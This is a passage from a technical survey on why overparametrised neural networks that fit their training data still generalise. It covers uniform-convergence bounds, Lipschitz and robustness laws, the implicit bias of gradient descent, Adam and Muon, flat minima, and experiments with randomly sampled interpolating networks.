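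The gap in these examples is harmless because the classifier does worse on the reversed set than on new data. The result therefore doesn't rule out one-sided bounds, though Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no standard technique that gives a purely one-sided bound. The result also doesn't settle the case of training with weight decay, and *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) adds that uniform bounds could still be tight on real datasets.

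Other researchers found ways around the obstacle. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies the uniform bound to a substitute for the trained function, such as one fitted to the same inputs with the label noise removed, and separately bounds how far the two functions differ in true risk and in training error. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) instead considers only functions that have zero training error on the given dataset. This excludes the problematic pairing of a classifier with its reversed training set.

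Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, made this second idea work for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the data exactly has an expected squared error of at most about

B² E|x|² / N,

where E|x|² is the average squared length of an input and B is at least the length of the true weight vector. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, a refined version of the bound for the shortest interpolating vector tends to exactly the noise level, which is the best any predictor can do. This is the strongest of the replies, but it covers linear regression and not neural networks. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) also proves generalisation in some settings where uniform convergence fails, by a method that does not use it.

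More generally, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when the model is overparametrised, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be tight for every source of data. The networks f and g above suggest why, since some sources of data agree with f between the corners and others agree with g, but both kinds produce the same four examples. Accounting for the training algorithm helps only partly, because an algorithm that does well on certain sources cannot have a bound that is tight on all of them. A tight bound probably has to assume something about the source of the data.

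### How much data do fitting networks need?

The networks with about √N parameters described earlier store the training inputs and look up their labels, and nothing in this construction makes them accurate on other inputs. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that they can do very badly when the data has two classes at least some distance c apart and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. For every such source of data and every N, some network with about √N parameters fits the training set and is right on at most 51% of new inputs. The proof adjusts the lookup so that inputs absent from the training set tend to get the wrong label. The result does not rule out networks of the same size that do well on new inputs.

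Yu and colleagues show that for any maximum width, and any method that produces fitting networks within it, some source with separated classes keeps accuracy at or below 51% for every training set. The source's input dimension is larger than the maximum width. More data or depth cannot make up for the narrow width on such a source.

They also give sufficient sample sizes. For each source with separated classes, some fixed number of parameters is enough to fit any training set drawn from it, however large. The reasoning is similar to the earlier covering argument, since a finite number of balls covers each class. If M is the smallest number of parameters that is enough, a network with at most M parameters that fits the data generalises once N reaches about M², ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. This follows from the VC bound, because V is at most of order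 M². With M = 1,000, that means about a million examples, ignoring constants. No fitting method can guarantee good accuracy on all such sources with substantially fewer than M² examples.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a network that small for every training set. Yu and colleagues give a fast algorithm that generalises with enough data, using networks with on the order of N²d parameters. The amount of data it needs depends on how many balls it takes to cover the classes, which in the worst case grows exponentially with d. On CIFAR-10, its test accuracy is no higher than that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

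### Limited slopes and nearby inputs

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. This restores a guarantee. Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant K, the true function has constant K*, and the targets are free of noise. If a new input x lies at distance r from a training input xᵢ, the network's output differs from yᵢ by at most Kr, and the true value differs from yᵢ by at most K*r. The error at x is therefore at most

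(K + K*) r.

For labels 0 and 1 with a threshold of ½, the network must give x the same class as xᵢ whenever r is below 1/(2K). In the spike example K is about a billion, so this guarantee covers only inputs within about half a billionth of a training input.

Even if the function is smoother, a new input may not be close to any training input. If every point of a d-dimensional cube must be within distance r of a training input, halving r requires about 2ᵈ times as many examples. The guarantee from smoothness is therefore useful only if the data occupy a much smaller part of the space.

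Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this argument into a bound on the average squared error over m test examples (x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ). If the network interpolates the training set, that error is at most

C² · (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ (|A₁(x′ⱼ − xᵢ)| + |y′ⱼ − yᵢ|)².

Here A₁ holds the weights of the first hidden layer, and C is the larger of 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it. For each test example, the formula uses the training example closest to it in input and label together. The bound assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the test set may have a different source from the training set. But evaluating the bound requires the test labels, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly, so the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a prediction.

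C can be very large for a deep network. To keep it small, Bapu and colleagues write down an interpolating network like Chen and Moore's, but do all the fitting in the first layer. This makes C = 1 at any depth, as long as the widths never increase from layer to layer. As before, the construction requires that no training input is a weighted sum of the others, so N can be at most d, which excludes CIFAR-10.

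Bapu and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, using networks with one hidden layer and a fixed test set of 20 images. For training sets of 20 to 200 images, the bound was on average 1.22 times the actual error of the constructed networks, but 34.5 times the actual error of networks trained from random starting weights. They attribute the looser bound for trained networks to their crude estimate of the Lipschitz constant, a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Above 200 images, the bound became looser for the constructed networks too. The bound was therefore close to the actual error only for tiny datasets and networks that are essentially linear on their training data.

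### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

If a small Lipschitz constant is what makes a fit trustworthy, we need to know when a network can have one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that it usually takes far more parameters than fitting alone. If a network fits noisy targets to well below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

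√(Nd/P),

up to logarithmic factors, for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Keeping K constant as N and d grow therefore takes about Nd parameters, or d times more than the usual count of one parameter per example.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional spheres and Gaussian distributions, among others. On such inputs, a function with limited slope is almost constant:

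P(|f(x) − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cK²)),

where c depends on the distribution. With d = 1,000 and K, t and c all equal to 1, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Now let the labels be random, 1 or −1. A fixed function cannot be near both values often, so one of the two has probability at most about e^(−d/K²). The chance that the function fits all N examples is then about e^(−Nd/K²), ignoring constants. A network with P parameters of moderate size can represent about eᴾ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit, P must be at least about Nd/K², which rearranges to the bound.

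This size is also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. We can place a smooth bump of radius 1 and height yᵢ at each xᵢ and add the bumps. The sum interpolates the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and takes N(d + 1) numbers to describe.

The theorem assumes label noise, because without it a small network might be able to represent a smooth function that matches the labels exactly. It also assumes weights of moderate size, which excludes the √N constructions. For networks of depth L, the bound weakens to √(Nd/(LP)), though L nearly disappears from the bound if the weight matrices stay small. The bound applies only to the function's steepest point. A spike network can be flat almost everywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the average squared slope of an interpolating function can be exponentially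 small.

They also applied the result to real images, which they called highly speculative. For ImageNet, they assumed that the images vary in about a hundredth as many dimensions as they have pixels. They calculated that a network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters for its predictions to resist small changes to the image. Existing networks trained for this purpose had at most about a billion. But they also cited an estimate of only about 40 dimensions for ImageNet. With their figure of 14 million images, that would give about 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions, which nobody knows well.

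Later work relaxed the assumptions. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a lower bound of order √(N/P) for any distribution on a bounded region, without the earlier factor of √d. They also proved a lower bound of order N^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. Among N points in a bounded region, some lie within about N^(−1/d) of each other, and if noise gives them different targets, a function that fits both must be steep between them. The second bound matters only when N is exponentially large in d. For 50,000 inputs in 2,352 dimensions, N^(1/d) is about 1.005. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have since extended results of this type from squared loss to the common classification losses.

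All these results limit how smooth a fitting network of a given size can be. They do not imply that a network with Nd parameters will be smooth after training. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between smoothness, fit and test error as an open problem.

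## Does gradient descent pick the interpolating networks that generalise?

Gradient descent tends to reach some interpolating networks rather than others, which researchers call implicit bias. For linear regression, we can calculate exactly which fit it finds. For deep networks, theorems describe some features of the fit but do not show that it generalises on data such as photographs. In experiments the fit usually does generalise, but a badly chosen starting point can lead to a perfect fit with poor test accuracy.

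### Linear regression with more weights than examples

Take the linear model f(x) = w · x with d weights and N < d examples, and assume that no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Writing rᵢ = w · xᵢ − yᵢ for the errors, the gradient of the squared loss is

(2/N) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ.

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it is always such a sum. With small enough steps the loss goes to zero, so w converges to a weighted sum of the inputs that fits the data.

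This limit is shorter than any other interpolating vector v. Both vectors fit the data, so (v − w) · xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w is a weighted sum of the xᵢ, it follows that (v − w) · w = 0, and by Pythagoras

|v|² = |w|² + |v − w|².

So gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator. With the inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the targets in a row y, its formula is

w = y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

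which is the one-layer solution that Chen and Moore wrote down without any training.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5. The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit it. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, it goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time as it converges to (1, 2). The squared length of this solution is 5, against 25 for (5, 0). At the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (5, 0) predict 5.

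If gradient descent starts anywhere else, it ends at the interpolator closest to its starting point, as Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. If it starts at (4, −2), where the output is 0, it adds (1, 2) and ends at (5, 0). Stochastic gradient descent converges to the same point, because each of its steps also adds a weighted sum of training inputs.

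Whether the shorter solution is better depends on the rule that generated the data. Gradient descent from zero has found the true rule if that rule is x₁ + 2x₂, but if the true rule is 5x₁, the learned solution's prediction at (1, 0) is off by 4.

### Small changes to the training method

The solution also depends on how we write the model and take the steps. All the methods in this table fit the same example exactly:

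| Training method | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), with x₂ divided by 10 | (4.81, 0.096) | 4.81 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, with weights u₁² and u₂², from u₁ = u₂ = 0.001 | (0.0016, 2.4992) | 0.0016 |

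Dividing x₂ by 10 only changes its units, but x₂ then needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the output, which increases the norm of the weights. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down, so here both weights stay equal. Of all the solutions that fit the data exactly, this one has the smallest maximum absolute weight.

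In the last row, the model is still linear in x, but the gradient for each u is proportional to u itself. With r for the error and s for training time,

du₁/ds = −4ru₁ and du₂/ds = −8ru₂.

The logarithm of u₂ therefore grows twice as fast as that of u₁. When both parameters start tiny, u₂ grows large enough to nearly fit the data while u₁ is still negligible, so the solution is sparse, with almost all the weight on one input. If both start at 1 instead, the prediction at (1, 0) is 1.35, close to the 1.4 that an ordinary linear model gives from the same initial weights.

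This is a simple case of a linear diagonal network. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) counts these networks among the few models whose bias researchers can calculate when training is far from the near-linear regime. Vardi writes that the starting scale has a similar effect in classification when training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰.

### Very wide networks

The regression result carries over to networks wide enough to behave like linear functions of their parameters. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, f₀ the column of starting outputs, y the column of targets and J the Jacobian at the start. Training then ends near

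θ = θ₀ + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(y − f₀),

which is the interpolating setting of the linearised network closest to θ₀. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, several proofs show that the real network and its linear approximation also agree closely at typical new inputs, so the approximation can predict test error.

The assumptions are the same as in the earlier convergence proofs, including a very wide network and parameters that hardly move. The meaning of "closest" also depends on the step sizes, because moving the weights of a layer that takes larger steps counts as a shorter distance. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that near-linear training fails on functions that depend on the input only through a single projection a · x, so a network has to leave this regime to learn them.

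### Classification and the largest margin

Cross-entropy has no minimum on separable classes, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can converge. With labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the margin of example i is yᵢf(xᵢ). Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights under gradient descent converges to the largest-margin direction, which is the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin over the training set is largest.

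The loss of a correctly classified example falls roughly like e^(−margin), and so does its contribution to the gradient. An example with margin 5 contributes about 148 times as much as one with margin 10. If the weights double, the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights.

Standard bounds then guarantee a low test error if the margin is large enough for the number of examples. But gradient descent approaches the largest-margin direction very slowly. After T steps, its distance from that direction is generally of order 1/log T, so cutting the distance at 1,000 steps to a tenth takes about 10³⁰ steps. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that good generalisation does not require so many steps.

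Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases is homogeneous with power L + 1. Its normalised margin is the smallest training margin divided by |θ|^(L+1), where |θ| is the length of the parameter vector. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

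They also showed that any direction in which the parameters settle is a stationary point of the margin problem, meaning it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. But Vardi stresses that such a point may not even be a local optimum. The theorem also concerns the margin relative to the size of the parameters, and it is unclear whether the known generalisation bounds based on this margin are tight enough for realistic amounts of data.

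In Lyu and Li's experiments with networks trained on MNIST images, the normalised margin grew slowly at a fixed step size, reaching only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### ReLU networks with one input

With one input, we can see what small weights mean for the fitted function. A hidden unit contributes a ReLU(wx + b) to the output, which changes the slope of the graph by |aw| at the point where the unit switches on. Since

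|aw| ≤ (a² + w²)/2,

the total change of slope along the graph is at most half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the biases. Small weights therefore force the graph to bend little in total.

Return to the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The earlier family of fits, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + c ReLU(x − 2), has a total change of slope of 3 + |c|. The tent

1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

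also fits and changes slope by only 2, from 1 to −1. No fit can do better, because the graph must rise by 1 between the first two points and fall by 1 between the last two. By comparison, a spike of height 1 and half-width one billionth has a total change of slope of 4 billion, so a preference for small weights rules out the spike constructions.

Weight decay explicitly favours small weights, but it is harder to prove that plain gradient descent does too. Vardi lists results showing that, for classification with one hidden layer, gradient descent is biased towards functions with few straight pieces. Even if training always chose the function that bends least, the network might not generalise. The tent, for example, predicts −1 at x = 3, which is wrong if the true curve returns to zero and stays there.

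### Flat minima

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss around a solution. Small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it a lot at a sharp one. As explained earlier, gradient descent cannot normally settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent also tends to push it out of sharp minima.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trace the link between flat minima and generalisation to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued that the parameters at a flat minimum need fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description and should generalise better. In experiments, stochastic gradient descent has often generalised better than gradient descent on the full training set. The idea that flat minima generalise better also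 led to methods that search for them deliberately.

The main objection is that flatness can change while the function stays the same. The earlier network f(x) = abx computes the same function at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (4, ¼), but the second minimum is about eight times as sharp. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can also change the sharpness without changing the function, so sharpness alone cannot determine the test error.

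One way around this is to compare functions only at their flattest parameter settings. For abx with ab = w, the lowest curvature is 4|w|, which depends only on the function. But flatness cannot explain every case. In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) are equally flat, although they predict 1 and 5 for the input (1, 0).

Uniform stability, or low sensitivity to single training examples, guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but it is not necessary. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) argues that minimum-norm regression can predict well without uniform stability.

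### Perfect fits from a bad starting point

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested how strongly stochastic gradient descent favours solutions that generalise. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels at random, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the true labels.

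The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Additions to stochastic gradient descent | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum (each step repeats part of earlier steps) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
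| Crops, flips and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Without the three additions, the networks fit the training set equally well from both starts, but their test accuracy differed by 29 points. From the bad start, the weights moved by only about 21% of their final length, compared with 95% from the random start. This resembles the linear case, in which training stops at the nearest fit. With all three additions, the weights moved much further and test accuracy largely recovered.

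The margin theorem holds from any starting point, but it is compatible with this result because there can be many stationary points, the approach to them is slow, and the theorem excludes networks with skip connections, such as ResNet18. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit measures such as weight decay matter more than researchers had thought. However, 84.8% from a random start without any of these measures is still good, so the experiment mainly shows that the starting point matters. It doesn't show whether gradient descent is responsible for that 84.8%, since an interpolating network chosen at random might do as well.

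### Adam and Muon

Most large networks are now trained with variants of gradient descent such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If Adam uses only the latest gradient, it becomes sign descent. Muon, a newer method, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update acts about equally strongly in every direction.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the margin results to these methods. Each method tends towards stationary points of a margin problem, but they measure the size of the parameters differently:

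- gradient descent uses the sum of squares;
- Adam uses the largest single parameter;
- Muon uses the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector.

The proofs require a homogeneous network with a smooth activation function, such as ReLU(z)², and steps that shrink over time. They also assume that the direction of the parameters converges. In an experiment on 2,048 MNIST digits, each type of method achieved the largest margin by its own measure, including with ordinary ReLU. The theorem extends to ReLU only under an extra condition, which did not seem to hold in this experiment.

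Small implementation details can change which solution training converges to. Muon divides the gradient by its length plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this constant makes practical Muon converge to the same margin solution as gradient descent in linear classification. Once the gradient is much smaller than 10⁻⁷, Muon divides by an almost fixed number, so its steps become proportional to the gradient. Gronich and Vardi leave out the corresponding constant in Adam because it is usually negligible in practice. The theorems therefore describe a stage of training that ordinary runs may never reach.

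Differences can also appear much earlier. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied data with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other, so the best boundary is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while sign descent learns a bent one that makes fewer errors under certain conditions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights, so it does not concern interpolation directly. In their experiments, Adam with momentum also learned a bent boundary.

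This doesn't make Adam better in general. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which stochastic gradient descent often found flatter solutions and did better on test data than adaptive methods like Adam. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a plausible reason for the mixed results. Adaptive methods can quickly learn to use rare features, which helps if those features are reliable and hurts if they are predictive only by chance in the training set.

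### Proofs and observations for deep networks

A complete explanation needs a proof that training reaches a certain kind of fit and a proof that such fits generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the second proof is missing. They know of no theorem that links the low norm or smoothness of a single function to generalisation without further assumptions. The norm-based bounds discussed earlier apply to whole classes of functions. Low norm also depends on how we write the model, as the change of units showed.

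*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that stochastic gradient descent can fit the training set and find a network that generalises. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and makes the strong assumption that a flat boundary separates the classes. The paper also shows that with ReLU units, the loss has bad local minima even on this simple data. In one example, stochastic gradient descent probably gets stuck if the network is small but probably reaches a global minimum if it is large.

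For deep ReLU networks without biases or skipped layers, the margin theorem only partly covers the first part, because a stationary point may have a small margin. Most networks in use are not homogeneous, and Gronich and Vardi cite results for only certain non-homogeneous networks, all for gradient descent. So there is still no theorem that explains why image networks trained from random starts usually generalise.

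## Would an interpolating network chosen at random generalise?

A randomly chosen interpolating network will probably generalise if a large enough share of the possible parameter settings produce the true function. The proof takes a few lines and does not involve gradient descent. In small experiments, random interpolating networks do much better than guessing but usually worse than networks trained by gradient descent. How much the theorem explains about ordinary networks depends on whether real data come from functions that the architecture is relatively likely to produce with random parameters.

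### Guess and Check

According to the volume hypothesis, networks that generalise fill most of the parameter space occupied by interpolating networks. If this is true, a training method needs no special bias towards networks that generalise, as long as it isn't biased towards those that don't.

The Guess and Check procedure tests this directly by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random from a fixed distribution until the network classifies every training example correctly. The resulting network is a random sample from all the interpolating networks. The chance that it comes from a particular group of them is proportional to the group's "volume", meaning its probability under the distribution that supplies the weights.

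The procedure is extremely slow. If each guess labelled two-class examples by coin flip, fitting 16 examples would take 65,536 guesses on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. Real networks can need fewer guesses, but the number still grows so fast that experiments stop at a few dozen examples.

### A bound for random interpolating networks

Suppose that a fraction p of the parameter space computes the true function exactly, that the labels contain no noise, and that the N training inputs are independent draws. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, a random interpolating network has a true risk of at most

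t = (log(1/p) + log(1/δ)) / N,

with natural logarithms.

The proof compares two volumes. Parameter settings that compute the true function fit every training set, so the interpolating networks always fill at least a fraction p of the space. Now take any setting whose true risk is above t. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − t, so it fits all N with probability below

(1 − t)ᴺ ≤ e^(−tN).

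Averaged over training sets, the bad networks that happen to fit therefore fill at most e^(−tN) of the space. The chance of drawing a bad network is the bad volume divided by the total interpolating volume, which on average is at most

e^(−tN) / p.

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, log(1/p) is 693.1 and log(1/δ) is 4.6. The bound is then 0.698% with 100,000 examples, but 70% with 1,000, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The confidence level has little effect, since lowering δ to 0.0001 only raises the bound for 100,000 examples to 0.702%. This smaller δ implies that for at least 99% of training sets, at most 1% of the interpolating volume has an error above 0.702%. Spike networks that are wrong almost everywhere still exist, but they fall within that 1%.

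Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a slightly looser version in a different way. Guess and Check needs about 1/p guesses to find the true function, so in effect it picks from about 1/p functions that were fixed before anyone saw the data, and bounds for finite lists of functions apply. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, compare volumes as above.

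The number of parameters affects the bound only through p. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network described earlier has 55,525,696 bits of parameters. If only one setting of those bits computed the true function, p would be 2^(−55,525,696), and the bound for 50,000 images would be about 770, which is useless. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, p would have to be at least about 2^(−7,200), which means that all but about 7,200 of the 55 million bits would have to be irrelevant to the function.

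### Small networks inside large ones

Most of the bits can be irrelevant if a much smaller network computes the true function. Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of W units and no biases, and suppose that w hidden units would be enough. Give w of the units the weights of the small network, and set the outgoing weights of the other W − w units to zero. The incoming weights of those surplus units then make no difference. This fixes dw incoming weights and W outgoing ones, and leaves everything else free. If each weight has Q equally likely values, one of which is zero, then

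p ≥ Q^(−(dw + W)).

With d = 100, w = 10 and W = 1,000, only 2,000 of the 101,000 weights matter. At two bits per weight, p is at least 2^(−4,000), and the bound for 100,000 examples is 2.8%. If all the weights mattered, the bound would be 140%.

In deeper networks, each kept unit must give zero weight to all the surplus units in the layer before, which constrains about wW weights per layer. Buzaglo and colleagues found that fewer parameters need to be constrained in networks that multiply each unit's weighted sum by a separate scaling factor, as many practical designs do in some form. Setting that factor and the bias to zero switches a ReLU unit off, so its outgoing weights no longer matter. For w = 10 and W = 1,000, the number of constrained parameters per layer falls from 10,010 to 2,100, out of about a million.

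Requiring a narrow network to exist restricts the true function. If the network's first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, the function must ignore some directions in the input space. (Image networks with shared weights largely avoid this problem.) Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small the hidden network would have to be for their bound to match the errors of real ImageNet classifiers. The figure was about 241,000 parameters for ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, and about 159,000 for the deeper ResNet50, which has an error of 25%. The bound would explain these errors if networks of that size could label ImageNet perfectly, but nobody has shown that they can.

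### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

The counting argument fails when weights can take any value in a range, because settings in which some weights are exactly zero have no volume. Madhow and Wang replace exact copies of the small network with approximate ones. They let each copied weight vary slightly, and they switch off each surplus unit by giving it a strongly negative bias and tiny incoming weights from the copied units. The surplus unit then outputs zero, so the weights leaving it can take any value. Only about wWL of the roughly W²L weights have to stay within narrow ranges.

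Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth ℓ stays within τ/2 of the true function at every possible input. Draw a larger network, of width W and depth L, at random from those with bounded weights that fit N noiseless targets to within τ. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which it is off by more than τ is at most about

wℓWL / N,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The depth ℓ appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer. With w = 10, ℓ = 3, W = 1,000 and L = 10, the formula starts to be useful at around 300,000 examples, whereas the large network has nine million weights between its hidden layers. The logarithms and constants would push the real figure higher.

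If no small network approximates the true function well, the guarantee weakens quickly as the input dimension d grows. For functions with smoothness index β, Madhow and Wang obtain an average error that falls like N^(−β/(β + 2d)), where N is the number of training examples. With β = 2 and only ten input dimensions, ten times as much data divides this error by about 1.23.

They also allow an adversary to change m of the N targets by a bounded amount. The random network must fit the false targets too, yet its error against the true function is at most about

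W(wL + m)ℓ / N.

The proof adds narrow bumps to the small network, one at each corrupted example. This requires extra width of about m/L, a large enough range of weights, and inputs whose first coordinates do not concentrate at a single value. If m stays fixed while N grows, the error bound still goes to zero. But if a constant fraction q of the targets is wrong, the bound cannot fall below roughly Wq. With 1% of targets corrupted, the bound is useless for networks wider than about 100 units. Madhow and Wang state this last result for a particular choice of N, with depth proportional to N, and note that it slowly weakens for larger training sets.

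### When random interpolators have no error at all

A result from December 2025 gives a stronger conclusion under stricter assumptions. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* proves that a random interpolating network has exactly zero error, with probability one, once the number of examples reaches

P − D + 1,

where D is the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the true function. The targets must be noiseless, the architecture must be able to represent the true function, and the inputs must come from a continuous distribution. The activation function must also be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. This covers tanh and the sigmoid but excludes ReLU.

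As in the earlier count of equations and unknowns, each new example almost surely removes at least one dimension from any piece of the solution set that contains wrong functions. After P − D + 1 examples, these pieces have dimension at most D − 1, so they have no volume compared with the D-dimensional set of right answers.

For linear regression only one setting is right, so D = 0 and the theorem asks for P + 1 examples, which is more than the number of weights. Redundancy makes a large difference. In the one-layer network above, with tanh in place of ReLU, the surplus units leave d(W − w) incoming weights free, so D is at least that large. The threshold is then at most

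W(d + 1) − d(W − w) + 1 = W + dw + 1,

or 2,001 examples for a network with 101,000 weights. This is one more than the number of weights that mattered in the counting argument.

The exact result is fragile because the parameter settings that fit the data exactly form a set with no thickness, and a computer never samples from such a set. For settings within a small distance ε of an exact fit, the theorem's squared error is at most (qε)² with probability 1 − O(ε), where q bounds how fast the network's output can change with its parameters. Neither q nor the constant in O(ε) is necessarily small for a large network.

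### Experiments with a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), after comparing Guess and Check with stochastic gradient descent on small two-class problems. They found that the two methods gave similar test errors at the same normalised training loss, and concluded that generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

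Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small image network from 1998, that all fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. Average test accuracy was 82.8% for Guess and Check and 83.6% for stochastic gradient descent when weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments. Gradient descent reached 96.3% when the starting weights were on the usual, smaller scale.

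Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases leaves every predicted class unchanged. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale because large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies all 16 images correctly, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero and training almost stops. When Peleg and Hein instead started gradient descent at the usual scale from random networks that already fitted the data, it improved nearly all of them.

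Both methods did far better than the 50% error expected from guessing. The architecture therefore seems to provide a useful bias by itself, and good training reduces the error further, from about 17% to 4%.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks did better under gradient descent but about the same under Guess and Check. The probability that a random guess fitted the data hardly changed with width either. Extra depth always hurt Guess and Check, and either hurt gradient descent or made no difference. They warn against a general conclusion about depth, since their training sets had at most 32 images and deeper networks often do well with more data.

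### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem for which they could prove results. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from N measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are weighted sums of a few of them. The model is a product of L matrices with inner width W, optionally with an activation function between them.

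Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check can fail to generalise when the network is very wide. If the activation function is antisymmetric, such as tanh or no activation, then as the width W grows, a random setting that fits the measurements does no better on the rest of the matrix than a setting drawn without looking at the data. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. For a 5 × 5 matrix, 15 measurements then contain no information about the remaining ten dimensions. In the two-layer linear case, gradient descent provably recovers the matrix if the starting weights are tiny and the measurements are suitable. They believe theirs is the first proof that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent.

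This is compatible with the bound for random interpolating networks. In the embedding argument, the penalty for switching off surplus units grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed N the bound gives no guarantee for very wide networks.

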